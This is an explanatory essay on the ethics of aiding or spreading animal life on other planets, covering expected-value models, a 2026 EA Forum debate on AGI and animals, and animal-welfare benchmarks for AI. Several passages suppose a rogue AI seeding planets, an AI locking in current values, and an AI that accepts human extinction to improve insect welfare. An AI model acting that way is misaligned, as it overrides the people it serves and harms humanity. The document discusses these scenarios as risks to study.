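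Some people also think that untouched alien life has value in itself. The philosopher Holmes Rolston extends a similar respect even to lifeless worlds such as Jupiter. According to *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), the majority view in the ethics of extraterrestrial life is that only sentient beings have moral status in their own right, although many writers urge caution. On that view, an ecosystem has no claim of its own to weigh against the suffering of its animals. Anyone who values untouched nature for itself will still object to safe help, because it would change a world that had developed without us. But that value would have to outweigh the animals' suffering, and few people regret the eradication of smallpox on the grounds that the virus was natural.

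The most serious practical objection to aiding alien animals is our ignorance. On Earth, removing a predator can let its prey multiply until they starve, and we would know far less about an alien ecosystem. Gros warns that if humans landed on a planet with complex life, microbes from one world could attack plants and animals from the other, whose immune systems might not recognise them. He expects at best something like one of Earth's mass extinctions, with recovery taking one to ten million years, and at worst the death of almost all the planet's multicellular life. A rescue mission would therefore have to be completely sterile, and nobody can yet guarantee that for a spacecraft.

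This objection would not apply if the methods were safe for both individual animals and the ecosystem, but it would be hard to know that they were. A report from K2-18b, for example, would take 124 years to reach Earth, and the reply would take just as long, so a probe there would have to make most decisions itself. It could start by observing for several generations, then treat the animals in one isolated lake, and go no further unless they were clearly better off.

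## Models, forecasts and tests of what advanced AI would do

A probe running a rescue mission 124 light years from home would need AI to make its decisions. The same sort of AI could make it much easier to fill lifeless planets with animals. Several people have used simple models, forecasts and tests of existing AI systems to try to work out whether such AI would do more good than harm.

### How AI could make things worse

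The most direct danger is that AI makes it easier to seed other planets with life. If it could design both the spacecraft and the microbes, a mission like Gros's might no longer need a team of specialists, and a moratorium would be harder to enforce. AI could also prolong suffering that nobody started by causing value lock-in, a state in which the values that shape the future can no longer change.

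Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, thinks an AI that served humans well would probably have roughly the values of an average person today. Most people accept factory farming and give little thought to suffering in the wild. If an AI made those attitudes permanent, it might never help animals on other planets, even if it could do so easily. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* suggests that the moment when AI systems fully take over the training of their successors may be our last chance to influence how animals fare in the far future.

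Attitudes other than indifference could also become permanent. In *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)* (Tremlett, 2026), a live online discussion, Lee Wall worries about locking in the belief that natural systems are good as they are and that we should leave them alone. An AI with that belief might work hard to protect an alien forest but do nothing for the animals starving in it.

Eckerström Liedholm also cites Tomasik's work on simulated animals. An AI studying evolution might simulate Earth's history thousands of times with small changes. Nobody knows whether simulated animals could be sentient, but if they were, each simulation could contain as much suffering as the real history, without requiring a habitable planet.

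The possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit of reducing suffering on Earth. Suffering on Earth can't fall below zero, as Eckerström Liedholm points out, but an AI could seed a vast number of planets or run a vast number of simulations. On a suffering-focused view, an AI that ignores animals is therefore a bad gamble. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, and has no idea which predominates in nature, would have no reason to expect extra animals to make the world better or worse.

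### How AI could help

AI could reduce the ignorance that makes intervening in nature risky. For example, if it could predict how vaccinating a million rabbits would affect their food supply and the local foxes, people could help wild animals with more confidence, first on Earth and perhaps later elsewhere.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* quotes the philosopher David Pearce, who argues that only humans, or the superintelligent minds that succeed them, could phase out cruelty in the rest of the living world. He thinks their responsibility might eventually extend to stewardship of our Hubble volume, roughly the part of the universe we can observe. If Pearce is right, even someone who cares only about reducing suffering has a reason to want humanity to survive.

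This depends on people wanting to help, but at the symposium, Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering suggested that a weak desire might be enough. Most people feel at least a little sad when hyenas eat a baby gazelle alive, and they might act on that sadness if they could simply tell an AI to prevent it while keeping nature beautiful and ecosystems complex.

Another participant, who posts as Jo, doubted that many people would ever ask. Jo also argued that human intentions have so far had almost no effect on the total welfare of animals, because it has depended mainly on how people use land. A society that loved animals could end up with far more of them living badly than a society that disliked them. Stewart's point is stronger for the far future than for the past, since advanced AI would make it much easier to act on a mild preference. But AI would also make it easier to act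 on a mild preference for wilderness on Mars.

### Whether there would be much wild nature to spread

Some people expect wild nature to matter very little in a future with advanced AI, because a civilisation with much better ways to make oxygen, food or building materials would have little practical use for forests. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that humans have so far mostly reduced wild animal populations, by destroying habitats. They expect fewer animals per person in the future than today, even if humans terraform planets.

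Jo agrees that terraforming is fairly unlikely, because biodiversity would become less useful. In another discussion, Tristan Katz replied that settlers might still want ecosystems to maintain an atmosphere. Jo's reason also doesn't apply to someone like Mautner, who values life for its own sake.

Even a small chance of AI seeding other planets with animals could matter more than everything else. Jo put the chance of a rogue AI spreading animals at 0.1% or less, and thought an AI friendly to humans was at least ten times more likely to terraform planets. A 1% chance of an AI seeding a million planets would mean an expected 10,000 new planets with animals. Jo therefore considered AI probably good for animals but bad in expectation, and added that this judgement was too uncertain to act on.

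Toby Tremlett, who hosted the symposium, countered that terraforming might require extremely capable AI, and that the more capable an AI is, the harder it may be to control. If so, most AIs able to terraform planets would be rogue. Jo was not sure that either premise was true, and thought humans might terraform planets without such AI.

### Two models of settling space

In their first model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the expected value of a future in which humanity, roughly as it is now, settles space and takes animals with it. The result is positive if they weight each being by its number of neurons, but negative if they use the square root of that number.

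A human has very roughly a million times as many neurons as a small insect. As a simplified example, suppose every person has a good life and every insect an equally bad one, before weighting. If lives are weighted by neuron count, it takes a million insects to cancel out one happy person. If they are weighted by the square root of neuron count, it takes only a thousand. If settlers brought 100,000 insects per person, happiness would clearly outweigh suffering under the first method, but suffering would be a hundred times greater than happiness under the second.

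Earth has between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders per person, according to estimates that Brauner and Grosse-Holz use. At those ratios, both methods would give a negative answer in the simplified example. The positive answer depends on settlers taking far fewer insects with them, or on insects' lives being much less bad than people's lives are good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz stress that they have little confidence in their inputs, which include the welfare of insects and the chance that humans eventually improve wild animals' lives. Changing those inputs could reverse either result. The model also leaves out digital minds.

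Their second estimate is closer to Pearce's hope, because it asks whether settlers might relieve more suffering than they create. It takes the position of someone who gives no weight to creating happiness. The calculation has three main inputs:

- There is a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings or things we would care about if we knew more.
- In that case, altruists spend 25% of their resources on reducing what is bad about the existing situation.
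- Altruists have about 40 times the resources of people who want the opposite of what altruists want.

The two groups would then be expected to use about 5% of their combined resources (20% × 25% × 39/40) to relieve suffering and 2.5% (1/40) to cause harm deliberately. If a unit of resources relieves as much suffering as it could create, settlers do about twice as much good as harm.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz call these inputs "wild guesses". The benefit disappears if the 20% falls to about 10%, or if altruists devote 13% of their resources to relief instead of 25%. The 20% covers far more than alien animals, including the possibility that fundamental physics matters morally, so the chance of finding suffering animals within reach must be lower. Current biology and astronomy aren't enough to estimate how much lower. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also describe their result as an upper bound, because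 altruists might run out of suffering to relieve.

More seriously, the calculation counts only deliberate harm. The 2.5% therefore leaves out the suffering of animals on a planet that someone seeds out of love for nature, and the suffering in a simulation that a scientist runs out of curiosity. Side effects like these would cancel the benefit if they did as much harm as the two groups could do on purpose with another 2.4% of their resources.

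The combined resources exclude everything that people spend on other goals, which could be most of what they have. If that other spending were a hundred times larger than the combined resources, only about one part in 4,000 of it would need to cause harm to match the harm from deliberate cruelty. Incidental s-risks consist of this kind of harm, so the estimate gives little reason to think that settling space would reduce suffering overall.

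Elsewhere in the article, Brauner and Grosse-Holz write that conservationists don't want animals to suffer, but that their wish to preserve ecosystems may still lead them to oppose people who want to reduce wild animal suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are hopeful about compromise, since both sides could accept a living ecosystem with much less pain in it. Tomasik is less optimistic about a related case. Even if future people came to care about possible suffering in fundamental physics, he expects they would make physics more vivid, which he would oppose.

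Brauner and Grosse-Holz find only modest value in keeping humanity going so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space at all. In their model, keeping that option open is worth 0.07 on a scale where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9. They argue that descendants who would refuse on moral grounds would probably have settled space fairly humanely anyway, while indifferent ones would go ahead regardless.

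If humans don't settle other planets, aliens or a rogue AI might. Someone who expects human settlement to be bad should usually expect theirs to be worse, since they would be less likely to share human values. This makes human extinction look less attractive to a pessimist, but it doesn't make seeding a planet with life any better.

### The March 2026 debate

During the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), users voted on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" by placing themselves on a slider between disagreement and agreement. The EA Forum is a website for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that at least matches humans at nearly all mental tasks. Many users explained their votes in the discussion thread *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett,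 2026).

Eckerström Liedholm put the probability at about 30%. He required only that humans be as well off as they are now, but he required animals' good experiences to outweigh their bad ones by a meaningfully better ratio than today. He started from 50%, as someone with no information might, and lowered it mainly because he expected AI to adopt present human values and perhaps lock them in. He also thought that if AGI arrived within about five years, people would have little time to change those values first. He would raise his estimate if he saw good evidence that moral concern would keep expanding after AGI.

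Aidan Kankyoku, an animal advocate, gave a probability of about 70%. He still thought people should work specifically on making AI good for animals, since a 30% chance of failure was too high to ignore. Kankyoku and Eckerström Liedholm may also have had different animals in mind. Kankyoku thought humans were more likely to take factory farms to other planets than wild nature, whereas Eckerström Liedholm was mostly concerned with wild animals. AI could easily end animal farming by making cheap meat without animals, and this might not affect wild animals such as tadpoles at all.

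Katz considered three scenarios. In the first, AGI helps humans make better decisions, which he thought would greatly speed up efforts to help wild animals. In the second, AGI takes over decisions but reasons from human values to greater concern for animals. In the third, it takes over and locks in the values people have now. He thought AGI would most likely take over decisions, with the good and bad versions about equally probable. Those estimates imply at least an even chance of a good outcome for animals, yet Katz put it at 20%. He also said he would not accept such a gamble, so his answer may reflect how bad the third scenario would be and not only its likelihood.

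Other votes are just as hard to interpret. Jim Buhler voted "0% agree", but explained that he did not expect things to go badly for animals. He thought nobody had good reason to believe either outcome. Michael Dickens thought there was a 70% chance of a good outcome and wondered whether to vote in the exact middle, because the poll defined "probably" as 70%. Peter Wildeford noticed that the statement could mean either that whatever makes AI good for humans also makes it good for animals, or merely that the two outcomes tend to occur together. He chose a position near the middle to allow for both.

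Steven Rouk saw a slight majority on the "disagree" side in the final vote. Votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with few at "mostly agree". The slider had no labels for the first few hours, so some early voters may not have known which end was which. The voters were also a small, self-selected group who were unusually interested in AI and animals. The vote is therefore almost worthless as a forecast, though the arguments in the debate are useful.

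### Evidence from today's AI and public attitudes

If future AI adopts human values, people's current attitudes to wild animals may matter a great deal. Eckerström Liedholm reports surveys in which people express some moral concern for wild animals, but much less for those they regard as pests or find hard to relate to, such as rats and flies. Helping wild animals in certain narrow ways has some support, but he doubts that this would extend to large projects purely for the animals' sake. People's willingness to eat factory-farmed meat also suggests that stated concern often has little effect on behaviour.

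AI companies and universities have mostly ignored the subject. Eckerström Liedholm cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, only two of which explicitly mentioned animal welfare. None of about 70 courses on AI or computing ethics covered AI's effects on animals, although one discussed wildlife preservation.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 includes "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" in an unordered list of values that Claude should weigh. The phrase covers wild animals as well as farmed ones, but it doesn't specify how much weight they should get or whether Claude should try to relieve suffering that nobody caused.

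Researchers have also begun to test how AI models treat animals. AnimalHarmBench scores models' answers for the risk of harm to animals, and CompassionBench compares how much concern models show for sentient beings. Claude's AnimalHarmBench scores rose sharply between versions 4.5 and 4.6, around the time Anthropic added the line about animals. Kankyoku first thought the line might be responsible, but later attributed more of the rise to Anthropic's general approach of training models to have values.

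Good scores are weak evidence about what AI would do in space, because a model that gives a thoughtful answer about animal suffering may not consider it during another task. Jasmine Brazilek's contribution to the EA Forum debate, "Your AI Travel agent would book you a bullfight", tests compassion in AI agents. An AI planning a settlement on Mars could make a similar mistake on a far larger scale by choosing plants and insects for the soil without considering whether the insects might suffer.

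The AI that makes such decisions may also be very different from Claude. Today's models could shape the values of their successors, but nobody has shown that concern for animals would survive many generations of AI training AI. If future AI simply does what people ask, its concern for animals will matter less than what those people want.

In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient*, Dickens (2026) recalls that a decade ago he expected researchers to base AI on "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humans would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. He was fairly sure that this would include the welfare of all sentient beings. He no longer knows what to expect because researchers are now using other methods.

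### Could an AI care too much about small animals?

Giving AI a strong commitment to animals could be dangerous for humans. Eckerström Liedholm cites a warning by Roger Dearnaley about a "tyranny of the tiny", in which an AI adds up the welfare of humans and animals and finds that humans barely affect the total. Even if each insect or spider counted for only a millionth as much as a person, those on Earth would together count for at least a hundred times as much as humanity. An AI that cared only about the total might accept human extinction as a small loss if it improved life for insects, or for copepods, tiny crustaceans that are abundant in the sea.

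Eckerström Liedholm therefore wants AI to give animals some weight without making their total welfare its overriding goal. He suspects that an obedient AI would be easier to build than one with ideal values, and less likely to end in disaster for humans. Tremlett also prefers AI that lets people correct it, because our present values are probably wrong and we need time to improve them. Stewart worries that whoever controls an obedient AI might never allow that improvement. Obedience would protect humans from an AI that put copepods' welfare first, but animals would depend on the people giving the orders.

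Buhler's broader objection applies to every plan that depends on predicting how AI will affect animals. He argues that many considerations point in each direction, that we have surely missed others, and that any one of them could reverse the conclusion. For example, a campaign to make AI care about wild animals might lead it to relieve their suffering, or to create billions more of them in the mistaken belief that their lives were good. Buhler sees little reason to think that anyone's overall judgement would be better than chance, so he would not use such judgements to decide which causes to support.

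Buhler's argument is a good reason to distrust both the 30% and the 70%. It has less force against a narrow decision such as postponing a seeding mission, which clearly keeps a lifeless planet lifeless for now. But someone else might seed the planet later, less carefully. Buhler's critics would have to show they can predict such indirect effects well enough to act on them, or give a good reason for leaving them out.
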